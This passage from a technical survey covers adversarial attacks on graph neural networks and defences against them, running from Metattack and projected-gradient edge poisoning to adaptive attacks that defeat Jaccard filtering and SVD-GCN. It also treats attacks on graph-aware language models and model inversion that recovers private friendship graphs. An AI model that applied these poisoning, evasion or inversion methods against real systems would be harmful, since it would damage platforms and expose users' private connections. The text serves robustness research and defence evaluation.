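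Metattack computes gradients through 100 training steps of the simplified model that Nettack uses. It reverses the gradient's sign for existing edges, since those can only be deleted, then flips the edge with the highest score and retrains the model from a new starting point. Because the attacker doesn't know the test labels, it uses the model's predictions instead.

By changing 5% of the edges, the attack raised the error of a GCN from 16.6% to 24.5% on Cora-ML and from 28.5% to 34.6% on Citeseer, another citation network. On Citeseer, the attacked GCN did worse than a classifier that ignored the edges. A version of the attack that ignored the training steps raised the Cora-ML error only to 17.2%, so nearly all the damage came from differentiating through training.

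Another test supports the same conclusion. Zügner and Günnemann changed 25% of the edges in Cora-ML and compared weights trained on the clean and poisoned graphs. The clean-graph weights were 85% accurate on the clean graph and still 83% accurate on the poisoned one. The poisoned-graph weights were only 52% accurate on the clean graph.

About 80% of Metattack's changes were edge insertions, mostly between nodes of different classes. That pattern alone doesn't explain the damage, because a baseline that used all the true labels to randomly delete edges within classes and add edges between them reached an error of only 18.0%. Zügner and Günnemann did not determine what makes the chosen edges so harmful. *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025) has since applied the method to models that predict missing edges.

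### Projected gradient ascent on relaxed edges

Metattack commits to one edge at a time and never reconsiders it. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, adjusted all the edges together. They gave each pair of nodes a variable s between 0 (leave the pair alone) and 1 (flip it), so that the altered matrix is

A′ᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ + (1 − 2Aᵢⱼ) sᵢⱼ.

The attacker keeps the model's weights fixed and maximises the total loss over the nodes, subject to 0 ≤ sᵢⱼ ≤ 1 and Σ sᵢⱼ ≤ B, where B is the number of edges the attacker may flip. If p is the predicted probability of a node's correct class, the loss for that node is either the cross-entropy, −log p, or a capped margin loss, which is the highest probability of any wrong class minus p, up to a set limit.

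Each step moves s along the gradient and then projects it back into the allowed region. The projection subtracts the same number μ from every entry and clips the results to between 0 and 1. If clipping alone brings the sum of the entries within the budget B, μ is zero. Otherwise, the attacker finds the μ that makes the clipped entries add up to B by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. For example, with a budget of one edge and values of 1.1, 0.7 and 0.3 after a step, μ is 0.4 and the projected values are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

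At the end, the attacker has to turn the fractional values into real edges. Xu and colleagues treat each value as the probability of flipping that pair, draw 20 random graphs, discard those over budget, and keep the most damaging one. In the example, a draw flips only the first pair with probability 0.49, only the second with probability 0.09, neither with probability 0.21, and both with probability 0.21. Flipping both exceeds the budget. Because the attacker measures the loss on real graphs, a misleading fractional solution can waste the search but won't be mistaken for a successful attack.

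The same relaxation serves attackers who want to recover hidden edges from a trained model.

Xu and colleagues compared attacks that changed 5% of the edges. They also built a version for victims who retrain their model. It alternates between adjusting the edges and updating the model's weights. The table shows the percentage of test nodes misclassified.

| Attack | Cora, fixed model | Citeseer, fixed model | Cora, retrained | Citeseer, retrained |
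|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 28.9 | | |
| Metattack | 22.7 | 31.2 | 29.6 | 39.7 |
| Projected ascent, cross-entropy | 28.0 | 36.0 | | |
| Projected ascent, margin loss | 27.8 | 37.1 | | |
| Alternating version, cross-entropy | 26.4 | 34.1 | 30.8 | 37.5 |
| Alternating version, margin loss | 26.0 | 34.7 | 30.5 | 39.6 |

Projected ascent clearly beats Metattack on a fixed model, which Metattack was not designed to attack, but the two are about equal on a retrained model. Xu and colleagues caution that the retrained weights may be poor because they come from the alternating attack itself, so the last two columns could exaggerate the damage.

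These results weaken the 2018 conclusion about gradients. A single gradient poorly predicts the effect of adding or removing an edge, but a search can correct much of the error by taking many small steps and then testing graphs in which each edge is either present or absent.

### Poisoning label propagation

Label propagation is easier to attack because it has no weights to train. In *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2019) studied the case where the victim builds the graph from the data, joining each pair of records by an edge whose weight is given by the RBF kernel. The attacker flips a few of the known labels, which are +1 or −1, and leaves the graph unchanged.

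The predictions for the unlabelled nodes have a closed form,

ŷ_u = (D_uu − S_uu)⁻¹ S_ul y_l,

where S holds the edge weights, D the total weight at each node, y_l the known labels, and the subscripts u and l mark unlabelled and labelled nodes. The predictions are linear in the labels, so the attacker can compute the effect of any flip directly.

Suppose two unlabelled nodes are joined by an edge of weight 1. The first also has an edge of weight 1 to a node labelled +1, and the second has an edge of weight 0.1 to a node labelled −1. The formula gives 0.83 and 0.67, so both get the label +1. If the attacker flips the +1 label, both predictions become −1, and one label can decide a whole cluster in the same way.

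Choosing the best set of flips is still a hard combinatorial problem. Liu and colleagues gave each label a probability of being flipped, replaced the sign function with a smooth curve, and optimized the probabilities by gradient descent. On a collection of news articles, this method found better sets than flipping one label at a time, which often got stuck.

On MNIST images of 1 and 7, flipping three labels reduced accuracy from 98.46% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. The paper's abstract gives the number as two flips out of 50 labels. With 1,000 labels the attacker needed about five flips, so extra labels helped only slightly in this test. Hiding the true labels of the other nodes hardly helped, because the attacker could use the model's predictions instead.

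### The memory cost and block sampling

To rank every possible edge, an attacker needs a slope for every pair of nodes, including pairs with no edge. The memory needed grows with the square of the number of nodes. Zügner and Günnemann put Metattack's limit on an ordinary graphics card at about 20,000 nodes. In *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) calculated the size of the adjacency matrix for several standard graphs.

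| Graph | Nodes | All pairs | Existing edges only |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed (medical papers) | 19,717 | 1.56 GB | 1.77 MB |
| arXiv (research papers) | 169,343 | 115 GB | 23 MB |
| Products (items bought together) | 2.4 million | 24 TB | 2.5 GB |
| Papers100M (research papers) | 111 million | 49 PB | 32 GB |

An attack needs far more memory than the matrix alone, about 20 GB for PubMed. Geisler and colleagues therefore proposed an attack called PR-BCD, which looks at only a random block of pairs at a time:

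1. Draw a block of pairs at random and set their flip values to zero.
2. Take a gradient step on those values and project them onto the budget, as Xu and colleagues do.
3. Keep the pairs with the highest values and replace the others with new random pairs.
4. Repeat, then stop replacing pairs and refine the values that remain.
5. Draw real graphs from the final values.

The memory the search needs beyond the model's own grows with block size, not with the square of the number of nodes, but the search misses most pairs. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023), which mainly runs adaptive tests of defences, used blocks of one million pairs for 200 rounds on the arXiv graph, covering at most about 1.4% of its 14 billion possible edges.

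PR-BCD misses many node pairs, but this weakens the attack little, apparently because many different edges are about equally useful to the attacker. On Cora-ML, with 10% of the edges changed, PR-BCD reduced a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 64.5%, while projected ascent over all pairs reduced it to 66.2%. The size of the block mattered more on the larger graphs. On Products, changing about 2% of the edges reduced accuracy to below 60%, roughly the accuracy of a network that ignores the edges. Training and attacking the model on the arXiv graph took less than two minutes.

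Geisler and colleagues also found that cross-entropy, the usual loss, wastes much of the attack's budget on nodes that the model already misclassifies. Its slope with respect to the correct class's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that class. The slope is therefore 0.9 for a misclassified node with p = 0.1, but only 0.4 for a correctly classified node with p = 0.6. They replaced cross-entropy with the hyperbolic tangent of the margin between the highest wrong-class score and the correct class's score, which is steepest at the decision boundary and flat far from it. On common datasets, better losses could double the strength of an attack, so some earlier experiments probably made GNNs look more robust than they were.

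PR-BCD was also slightly stronger than Nettack against single nodes, though it had the advantage of attacking the real model directly, while Nettack works through the simplified one. None of these attacks is guaranteed to find the most damaging changes, so a better search might lower accuracy further than they did.

### Whether real attackers can rewrite edges

A budget set as a small percentage of edges can still allow many changes. In Products, 2% of the edges is more than a million. *RGDM* (2026) proposes a more robust graph model and tests it with Metattack and projected ascent at up to 25% of all edges, which in a graph the size of Cora is about 1,350 false or missing citations. Nettack's budget is small in absolute terms but large relative to the number of edges the target node has. For a node with three neighbours, it allows five changes, enough to cut all three edges and add two new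 ones.

Few attackers can change whichever edges they like. A researcher can cite anything in a new paper but cannot alter the reference lists of older papers. A fake account can send friend requests, but real users have to accept them. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) also argues that changing existing edges takes permission the attacker may not have, and that large changes can set off alarms.

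The limits on Nettack's changes only partly hide them. A graph that passes the test on neighbour counts looks normal in one overall statistic, but a moderator could still ask why an account suddenly has friends it shares nothing with.

In the more realistic tests, the attacker controls little, like a fraudster with a few hijacked accounts. When Nettack could edit only at five of the target's neighbours, a third of the Cora-ML targets were misclassified, compared with a tenth before the attack. Limited knowledge of the graph hindered Nettack less than limited control did. It could still do significant damage when it saw only the 10% of the graph closest to the target, provided it could edit the target's own edges, but it needed to see about 75% when it had to work through neighbours.

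In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Olatunji, Boenisch and colleagues (2025) describe two plausible attackers: someone who runs a few bot accounts, and someone who writes a hoax Wikipedia article and links it to genuine ones. Both add new nodes and choose their edges, which requires no control over existing accounts or articles. Several recent attacks work this way, including *PEANUT* (2026), which adds nodes with weighted edges and needs neither gradients nor the model's parameters.

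Geisler and colleagues justify the stronger assumptions as a worst case for testing defences. That is a good reason for a defender to use them, but the resulting accuracy figures are not estimates of what a typical fraudster could do.

### Graph models combined with language models

Since about 2023, researchers have connected graphs to large language models, which can read the text attached to each node. Computing gradients through such a model takes a lot of computation, so attackers usually use a small GCN to choose which edges to change and hope the changes also damage the larger model. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) criticizes gradient attacks for relying on signals from a particular model instead of properties of the graph, which would be a reason to expect them to transfer poorly.

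Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *TrustGLM*, found that how well an attack transfers depends heavily on the design of the victim model. LLaGA turns a node's neighbourhood into a sequence for the language model. Under Nettack, its accuracy fell from 87.8% to 50.0% on Cora and from 73.1% to 30.2% on a subset of Products. GraphPrompter gives the language model the node's own text along with the output of a GNN, and its accuracy on PubMed fell only from 94.4% to 94.1%.

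GraphPrompter was less secure in a test by Olatunji and colleagues, where Nettack reduced its accuracy on PubMed from 90% to 81% and Metattack reduced it to 77%. They let changes accumulate in one graph, up to 10% of all edges, while Zhang and colleagues altered a separate copy of the graph for each target. This may explain the difference in results.

They also found that evasion lowered LLaGA's accuracy more than poisoning did, the reverse of what Zügner and Günnemann saw in a GCN. After Metattack altered the edges in Cora, accuracy fell from 89% to 44% if LLaGA had trained on the clean graph, but only to 79% if it had trained on the altered one. This is probably because the altered edges produce sequences unlike any in the clean training data, and training on them lets LLaGA adapt.

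LLaGA has a further weakness that a realistic attacker could use. It pads the sequence with placeholders when a node has few neighbours. Olatunji and colleagues reduced its accuracy on Cora to 30% by replacing these placeholders with several well-connected but unrelated nodes.

A graph model that resists false edges may not resist false text. When Zhang and colleagues replaced a few words in each node's text with near-synonyms, GraphPrompter's accuracy on PubMed fell to 72.2%. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026) presents BadGraph, an attack that uses a language model to change both text and edges. In one of its tests, the accuracy of an ordinary GCN fell from 85.5% to 84.2% when only the text changed, to 78.7% when only the edges changed, and to 71.3% when both did. In the same test, projected gradient ascent lowered accuracy to 77.7%, but a random baseline lowered it further, to 74.9%,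 so the gradient attack was probably not at full strength.

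## Defences for graph models and the tests that broke them

Gradient attacks on graphs mostly add edges between nodes that have little in common. Researchers noticed this soon after Nettack appeared, and most of the defences they built delete such edges or give them less weight. Nearly all of these researchers tested their defences with attacks computed on an undefended GCN. In 2022, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues attacked seven of these defences directly in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* and found that most gave a GCN little or no protection.

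### Deleting edges between dissimilar nodes

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, examined Nettack's attack on one Cora-ML document that had three neighbours. They measured similarity with the Jaccard score, which is the number of words two documents share divided by the number that appear in either. Nettack had cut an edge to a similar document, with a score of 0.113, and added edges to two documents that shared no words with the target and so had scores of 0.

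Jaccard filtering came from an experiment in which a GCN learned a weight for each edge. After a Nettack attack, an ordinary GCN misclassified one node with 99.8% confidence, while the version with learned weights classified it correctly with 91.2% confidence. That version had given low weights to most of the edges between dissimilar nodes, so the researchers replaced the learned weights with a simple rule. Before training begins, Jaccard filtering deletes every edge between nodes whose Jaccard similarity is at or below a threshold. The researchers set the threshold to 0 in their tests.

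The filter hardly changed accuracy on clean graphs. For 40 nodes that Nettack had targeted, it raised accuracy from 2.5% to 60% on Cora-ML and from 2.5% to 77.5% on Citeseer. Wu and colleagues called the defence "attack-independent" because it worked about as well against three other attacks, but none of the four attacks was adapted to the filter.

### Simplifying or relearning the graph

SVD-GCN, from 2020, rests on the observation that Nettack mainly changes the fine detail of the adjacency matrix. Any adjacency matrix of an undirected graph is a sum of simple patterns,

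A = Σₖ λₖ vₖ vₖᵀ,

where the vₖ are its eigenvectors and the size of λₖ measures how much each pattern contributes. SVD-GCN keeps only the largest terms, typically 50 of them, and passes the result to a GCN.

Suppose a hub has edges to nine other nodes, and two other nodes, P and Q, have an edge only to each other. The hub's group contributes two terms, with λ = 3 and λ = −3, and the pair contributes two, with λ = 1 and λ = −1. If the defence keeps only two terms, it reproduces the hub's nine edges exactly and erases the edge between P and Q. The defence therefore favours the edges of nodes that have many, whether or not those edges are genuine.

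Pro-GNN, also from 2020, treats the adjacency matrix as something to learn. It starts from the graph it receives and adjusts the edge weights while it trains a GCN on them. Besides the classification loss, it penalises:

- distance from the original graph
- edges between nodes with different features
- a large number of edges
- a complicated overall structure, measured by the sum of the matrix's singular values (for a symmetric matrix, the sizes of the λₖ).

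### Trusting some neighbours less

GNNGuard reweights edges inside the GNN without changing the stored graph. Before each layer, it computes the cosine similarity between the current features of each pair of connected nodes. It ignores edges with a similarity below 0.1 and gives the others a weight that rises with their similarity. Because the features change from layer to layer, the weights do too.

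Soft-Median changes how a graph model averages the values of a node's neighbours. It takes the median of each feature across the neighbours and measures each neighbour's distance c from the resulting vector of medians. It then multiplies the neighbour's usual weight by a factor proportional to exp(−c/(T√d)), where d is the number of features and T controls how sharply the weight falls with distance.

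For example, four nodes in a neighbourhood have the value 1 and the attacker adds a fifth with the value −9. The ordinary average drops to −1, but the median is still 1. With one feature and T = 1, the false neighbour therefore gets a factor of e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005, and the weighted average stays very close to 1. The defence fails when false neighbours outnumber genuine ones, because the median then moves to −9. The attacker can reach that point by deleting genuine edges as well as by adding false ones.

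The 2022 study tested two other defences. RGCN represents each node by a mean and a variance and gives less weight to features with a high variance. GRAND randomly blanks out the features of some nodes during training and averages the remaining features over neighbours up to several steps away in the graph. It also trains the model to make consistent predictions across the random versions of the features.

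### What the defences cost

*A Simple and Yet Fairly Effective Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Ennadir, Abbahaddou and colleagues, 2024) timed four of these defences and its own, which adds random noise inside the model. The table gives the mean total training time with a GCN.

| Defence | Main extra work | Cora | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard filtering | One similarity per edge, once | 1.9 s | 12.3 s |
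| SVD-GCN | Low-rank approximation, once | 1.4 s | 4.6 s |
| RGCN | A variance for every feature | 1.2 s | 34.2 s |
| GNNGuard | One similarity per edge in every layer | 28.5 s | 731.3 s |
| Noise injection | Random draws | 1.3 s | 2.4 s |

Wu and colleagues found that Jaccard filtering added 7.5 seconds on Cora-ML with unoptimised code, so the filter adds little running time. GNNGuard took about 300 times as long as noise injection on PubMed, although its running time should grow only linearly with the number of edges.

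A full decomposition for SVD-GCN takes time proportional to the cube of the number of nodes. PubMed has seven times as many nodes as Cora, so a full decomposition would take nearly 400 times as long. The measured time rose only about threefold, probably because the software computed just the leading terms. Memory is a bigger problem because the simplified matrix has a non-zero entry for almost every pair of nodes. On PubMed, it takes nearly 900 times as much space as a list of the edges.

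Pro-GNN has the same memory problem and is much slower because it repeats the decomposition throughout training. Mujkanovic and colleagues could reproduce most of their experiments within a few hours, but expected those with Pro-GNN and GRAND to take several days on a GPU.

Soft-Median computes one distance per neighbour in each layer. The version in the 2022 study also replaces each node's direct edges with up to 64 weighted links, chosen by a random-walk method called personalised PageRank. PubMed would then have at most 1.26 million links, far fewer than the 389 million entries in its full matrix.

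### The 2022 evaluation

Before running any experiments, Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences into categories and picked seven, usually the most cited in each category. They used Cora-ML and Citeseer with five random data splits. They tuned the settings of most defences for robustness, and tuned the undefended GCN in the same way.

The global attacks were designed to make the model misclassify as many test nodes as possible by changing up to 15% of all edges. The local attacks targeted 120 chosen nodes one at a time, and could change at most twice as many edges as the target had neighbours. The researchers ran both kinds as evasion and as poisoning attacks.

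The standard attacks were computed against an ordinary GCN and then applied to each defence. The adaptive attacks targeted each defence directly, and the strongest result at each budget was kept. Projected gradient ascent usually worked best for global evasion. For global poisoning, the best attacks were Metattack and a new method that combines Metattack's gradients with projected ascent. The most effective attack on single nodes used no gradients. It tried every edge change at the target or its neighbours, kept the most damaging one, and repeated.

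Each defence needed different changes to the attack.

| Defence | How the researchers adapted the attack |
|---|---|
| Jaccard filtering | Considered only edges that pass the filter |
| SVD-GCN | Replaced the unstable gradient with an estimate of how much of each edge survives |
| Pro-GNN | Dropped the costly singular-value penalty, attacked several trained copies at once, and started from a successful attack on a GCN |
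| GNNGuard | Let gradients pass through the similarity cut-off and enlarged a tiny constant that made them unstable |
| RGCN | Attacked directly, enlarging one constant when differentiating through training |
| GRAND | Fixed the random draws and started from an attack on Pro-GNN |
| Soft-Median | Computed distances to all nodes, so that absent edges also had a slope |

These changes apply only to the search. The researchers always measured the final damage on the complete, unmodified defence.

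### Getting past the Jaccard filter

An attacker who knows about Jaccard filtering can avoid adding edges that the filter would delete. Suppose a model scores each document as its number of physics words minus its number of biology words, then averages that score over the document and its neighbours. The target contains three physics words and the word "method", so its own score is 3. An unrelated document with three biology words scores −3. If the attacker links the two documents and they share no words, the filter deletes the false edge.

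The attacker instead picks documents that contain three biology words and "method". Each shares one word with the target out of seven in total, so its Jaccard score is 1/7, or about 0.14, which passes the filter. The shared word does not weaken the attack. With two such neighbours, the average becomes (3 − 3 − 3)/3 = −1 and the model misclassifies the target.

The defender could raise the threshold to 0.15, but this would also delete genuine edges, such as the one with a score of 0.113 in Wu and colleagues' example. Mujkanovic and colleagues developed a first working attack on the filter in about half an hour. They found that successful attacks on the filtered GCN joined nodes of different classes just as often as attacks on an ordinary GCN, so the filter is poor at separating edges within a class from edges between classes.

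They also tried a similar filter on the much larger arXiv graph, with cosine similarity in place of the Jaccard score. It helped against a standard attack, but under an adaptive attack the GCN did slightly worse with the filter than without it.

### The collapse of SVD-GCN

Standard attacks waste much of their budget on SVD-GCN because it erases many of the edges they add. Gradients are also unreliable, since a small change to the graph can greatly alter the eigenvectors. The researchers avoided differentiating the eigenvectors. They kept the clean graph's leading eigenvectors fixed, added up the squares of node i's entries in them, and called the result Pᵢᵢ. It is close to 1 if the approximation preserves changes at that node and close to 0 if it erases them. They then estimated that a new edge between i and j would keep a share

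Wᵢⱼ = (Pᵢᵢ + Pⱼⱼ)/2

of its weight, and gave this share to the attack as a multiplier for each edge.

In the example with the hub, the score P is 1 for the hub, 1/9 for each of its neighbours, and 0 for nodes P and Q. The estimate is 0.5 for a false edge from node P to the hub, but only 0.06 for one from node P to a neighbour of the hub. Recomputing the approximation with each false edge in place confirms the ranking, giving a weight of 1.10 to the edge to the hub and 0.16 to the edge to the neighbour. When the false edge goes to the hub, the defence keeps it but reduces the genuine edge between nodes P and Q to a weight of only 0.12.

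The attacks on SVD-GCN favoured nodes with many neighbours. On Cora-ML, changing 2% of the edges brought SVD-GCN's accuracy below 24%. At the slightly larger budgets that the study highlights, accuracy fell as low as 9%, which is worse than the 14% or so expected from random guessing among the dataset's seven classes. By contrast, Ennadir and colleagues measured 78.4% for SVD-GCN on Cora after a standard Metattack had changed 5% of the edges.

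SVD-GCN's designers had tried their own adaptive attack and found the model vulnerable, but that attack did much less damage. Mujkanovic and colleagues also found that effective attacks on an undefended GCN can change the graph's main patterns as well as its fine detail, which undermines the idea behind the defence.

### Which defences kept an advantage

To compare global attacks over many budgets, the researchers measured how far a model's accuracy stayed above that of a network that ignores the edges. A defender whose model does worse than that network would be better off discarding the graph. For local attacks, they measured the share of targets still classified correctly, also combined over all budgets. Replacing standard attacks with adaptive ones lowered these scores by 40% on average.

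Almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN, and most of the others were about equal to it. Only GRAND and Soft-Median kept a clear advantage in some settings, though a smaller one than their designers had reported. GRAND did well on Citeseer but less well on Cora-ML. Soft-Median's designers had already tested it with adaptive attacks, but the new attacks still lowered its estimated robustness.

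Even these results may overstate how robust the defences are. Several groups had spent years improving attacks on the ordinary GCN, while the attacks on the defences were new. The true gap in robustness between GRAND and a GCN could therefore be smaller than the measured one.

The strongest attacks on GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft-Median deleted more edges than attacks on other models did. This makes sense for GNNGuard and Soft-Median, which can give less weight to a suspicious neighbour but cannot restore a deleted one. Attacks on GNNGuard also added edges between nodes with very similar features, presumably to get past its similarity check.

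Models that were more accurate on the clean graph also tended to resist attacks better, although the researchers caution that stronger defences might still involve a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

### Adversarial training and the memorised graph

Adversarial training was missing from the 2022 study. For GNNs it means attacking the current model at each training step and then training on the altered graph:

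minimise over θ the largest loss L(θ, A′) for any allowed graph A′.

Xu and colleagues reported gains from this method in 2019, but Mujkanovic and colleagues suspected the gains came from something else. They also pointed out that the method assumes a clean training graph. If the graph is already poisoned, training the model to be stable around it could reinforce the poisoning.

Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, confirmed that a model could be perfectly robust to evasion in earlier tests without learning to resist attacks on new data. Those tests gave the model the test nodes and their clean edges during training, so it could store the clean graph and use it in place of whatever graph it received later, with no loss of accuracy.

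The earlier method also used self-training, in which a first model labels the unlabelled nodes and a second model learns from those labels. On Cora, most of the extra robustness came from self-training. Adversarial training without it could make a GCN less robust.

Gosch and colleagues therefore kept the test nodes out of the training graph. They also replaced the GCN with GPRGNN, an existing model that learns how much to rely on neighbours at each distance. It gives a node the score

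γ₀h₀ + γ₁h₁ + γ₂h₂ + …,

where h₀ comes from the node's own features, h₁ from its neighbours, h₂ from two steps away, and so on. Suppose an attack leaves h₀ at 1 but changes h₁ to −1. With γ₀ = 0.3 and γ₁ = 0.7 the score is −0.4, which is wrong. If adversarial training shifts the weights to 0.6 and 0.4, the score is 0.2 and the prediction is correct. A GCN has no such weights to adjust.

Every model was tested with adaptive evasion attacks. The table shows accuracy on Citeseer after PR-BCD, which searches random blocks of node pairs, changed edges with no limit per node.

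| Model | No attack | 10% of edges | 25% of edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 72.0% | 51.7% | 38.0% |
| GCN, adversarially trained | 72.0% | 57.0% | 43.8% |
| Soft-Median | 72.9% | 61.0% | 52.6% |
| GPRGNN | 74.2% | 55.3% | 45.9% |
| GPRGNN, adversarially trained | 72.6% | 67.6% | 64.3% |

The flexible model and adversarial training clearly beat Soft-Median together, but neither helps much alone. The gains vary between datasets. On WikiCS, a graph of Wikipedia articles, adversarial training raised GPRGNN's accuracy under the 25% attack only from 50.0% to 54.1%.

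Some of this robustness probably comes from relying less on the graph. In a small example, GPRGNN learned to nearly ignore the edges when the training attack could rewrite whole neighbourhoods. Gosch and colleagues therefore designed a second attack, LR-BCD, which also limits the changes at each node to half its number of neighbours, rounded down. It ranks the possible changes by value and accepts each one only if it stays within the total budget and the budgets of both nodes. Models trained with this attack kept using the edges.

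The new limit is strict for nodes with few neighbours. A node with one neighbour has a budget of zero, so the attacker cannot change its edges. Most nodes in Cora-ML have fewer than three neighbours. An application where fake accounts can easily befriend new users would need a looser limit.

The extra training time depends on how many gradient steps each attack takes. With 20 steps, each training step needs about 21 gradient computations instead of one. Memory is less of a problem, because the attack works on blocks of node pairs. A graphics card with 11 GB was enough for every graph except arXiv.

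### Adding noise inside the model

Ennadir and colleagues proposed a much cheaper defence. Their NoisyGNN adds random Gaussian noise to the features between layers, both in training and when the model makes predictions. The idea is that noise blurs the small differences an attacker can cause. For a two-layer GCN, they bound the difference between the distributions of noisy outputs on the clean and attacked graphs by

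2(‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖ ‖X‖ ε)² / β,

where W₁ and W₂ are the layers' weights, X holds the node features, ε is the size of the change to the graph, and β is the variance of the noise. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. Doubling the noise variance halves the bound.

The bound is too loose to guarantee much. Adding or removing one edge makes ε equal to 1. If some document contains 16 words, each recorded as a 1, then ‖X‖ is at least 4. With both weight norms and β equal to 1, the bound for a single edge is at least 32. Two bell curves of the same width have a divergence of 32 when their centres are eight standard deviations apart, so an attacker could change the output completely without exceeding the bound.

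The paper also argues that a model with a low average error over all small changes must have a low error under the worst change. This doesn't follow, because if four possible changes cause errors of 0, 0, 0 and 8, the average is 2 but the worst is 8. The bound does not rely on this argument, because its derivation treats each altered graph separately.

In the experiments, three attacks changed 5% or 10% of the edges. The table gives accuracy at 10%.

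| Defence | Cora, projected ascent | Cora, Metattack | PubMed, Metattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard filtering | 72.2% | 76.7% | 67.4% |
| SVD-GCN | 65.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% |
| RGCN | 72.4% | 70.7% | 65.2% |
| GNNGuard | 69.9% | 74.7% | 84.1% |
| Noise injection | 73.4% | 74.5% | 73.3% |

Noise injection works reasonably well for a defence that takes little computation, and it can be combined with other defences. When Metattack changed 25% of Cora's edges, adding noise raised GNNGuard's accuracy from 69.5% to 72.4%. Adding noise also hardly reduces accuracy on clean graphs.

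The paper describes no edge attack adapted to the noise. An attacker who expects noise can average the gradient over many random draws, and 100 independent draws reduce the random error to a tenth. SVD-GCN's good results in the same table show how little a standard attack can reveal about a defence.

### Defences and benchmarks in 2026

New defences are still commonly tested with standard attacks. *GJDNet* (2026) presents a defence that separates different kinds of information in the graph and can refuse to classify suspicious nodes. The defence had the highest accuracy on Cora, Citeseer and a graph of Amazon products under an attack that alternates between changing edges and retraining the model. On PubMed, an older defence did better once the attack changed at least 10% of the edges. The other reported tests used Nettack and random changes, and none of these attacks was designed to target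 GJDNet's mechanism.

*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) reports over 453,000 experiments with seven attacks and eight defences. GNNGuard was the best defence on three citation graphs with strong homophily. When the attacker could change only one edge per target, GNNGuard misclassified about 5% of targets under evasion attacks and 6% under poisoning attacks. In the same evasion test on Cora, Nettack caused an ordinary GCN to misclassify about 30% of targets.

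These figures do not contradict the 2022 results, because Ngo and colleagues left out attacks built to defeat a particular defence. They wanted to model a practical setting where neither side knows the other's method. They did run PR-BCD directly on defended models and found little difference, but they did not customise the attack as Mujkanovic and colleagues had needed to for GNNGuard.

Another of their results suggests that the transferred attacks were weak. A simple baseline that chooses edges based on the nodes' degrees and features, without gradients or a substitute model, did more damage than every other attack in 19 of 45 evasion tests on defended models. An attack designed for an ordinary GCN may therefore lose most of its advantage against a defence, even if the defence has serious weaknesses.

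Low error rates can also be misleading when joined nodes often belong to different classes. On Chameleon, a graph of this kind, GNNGuard deleted every edge, so the model no longer used the graph and no attack changed any prediction. RUNG, a newer defence, did best on such graphs and kept most evasion attacks to a success rate of about 2%. It was less effective against poisoning, and the strongest poisoning attack misled it on 20.5% of targets on Squirrel, a similar graph.

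*GPromptShield* (2026) uses a harder test. It defends graph models that users adapt to new tasks through small learned additions to the input. The test includes about 2,700 altered graphs based on the collection that Mujkanovic and colleagues released. These graphs come from adaptive attacks on older defences, so they are more varied than graphs from Metattack or Nettack alone. But they were not made to attack GPromptShield, and Mujkanovic and colleagues warn that passing the test is only a minimum requirement. For example, SVD-GCN would have passed part of it if the collection had left out the graphs made to break SVD-GCN.

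## Recovering a private graph from a trained model, 2021 and 2022

A social network can train a GNN on its users' friendships and send the model to advertisers while keeping the friendships secret. An advertiser can then try to work out from the model who is friends with whom. Zhang, Liu and colleagues designed an attack for this purpose in *GraphMI* (2021). Like the 2019 attack by Xu and colleagues, it searches over fractional edges, but it looks for edges that make the model's predictions right instead of wrong. Their longer paper, *Model Inversion Attacks against Graph Neural Networks* (2022), added versions for attackers who can only query the model.

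### What the attacker starts with

The white-box attacker has the model and the features and label of every node, but not the adjacency matrix. In the advertising example, the features and labels might come from public profiles. The attacker also needs a rough estimate of the number of edges, which they can take from a public graph of the same kind.

The model learned to predict labels from the features and the real edges. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect it to predict the known labels best when it receives the real edges, so the attacker searches for a graph that makes these predictions as accurate as possible.

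### The search over fractional edges

Cora's 2,708 nodes form 3,665,278 pairs. The attacker gives each pair a weight aᵢⱼ between 0 (no edge) and 1 (an edge), and minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(a) + α S(a) + β‖a‖.

Here N is the number of nodes, and ℓᵢ(a) is the cross-entropy between node i's known label and the model's prediction on the weighted graph. Lowering this loss raises the probability of the known labels. The second term relies on homophily:

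S(a) = ½ Σᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ/√dᵢ − xⱼ/√dⱼ‖²,

where xᵢ holds node i's features and dᵢ is the total weight of its edges. This smoothness term penalises edges between nodes with different features. The third term penalises large weights, because most real graphs have few edges. Both penalties are light, with α = 0.001 and β = 0.0001.

All weights start at 0. The attacker takes 100 gradient steps of size 0.1. After each step, projection sets any negative weight to 0 and any weight above 1 to 1.

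Suppose a model averages a node's feature with those of its neighbours and predicts the positive class if the average s is above zero. The loss for a positive node is log(1 + e⁻ˢ). One positive node has the feature −1, so the model misclassifies it if it has no edges. Two other nodes have the features 3 and −2. Ignoring the penalties, the first step raises the weight of the edge to the node with feature 3 from 0 to 0.29. It would lower the weight of the edge to the node with feature −2 to −0.07, so projection resets that weight to 0. After the second step the first weight is 0.42 and the average is 0.18, so the prediction is correct and the attack has used the positive node's label to infer a probable edge to the node with feature 3.

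Labels often reveal less than this. If another node also had the feature 3, an edge to it would explain the label equally well, and the attacker could not tell which edge was real. If the positive node's own feature had been 2, the model would have predicted its label correctly without any edges, and the first step would have pulled about 1/25 as strongly towards the node with feature 3. In such cases the attack depends mainly on the smoothness term, which doesn't use the model.

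### From weights to a graph

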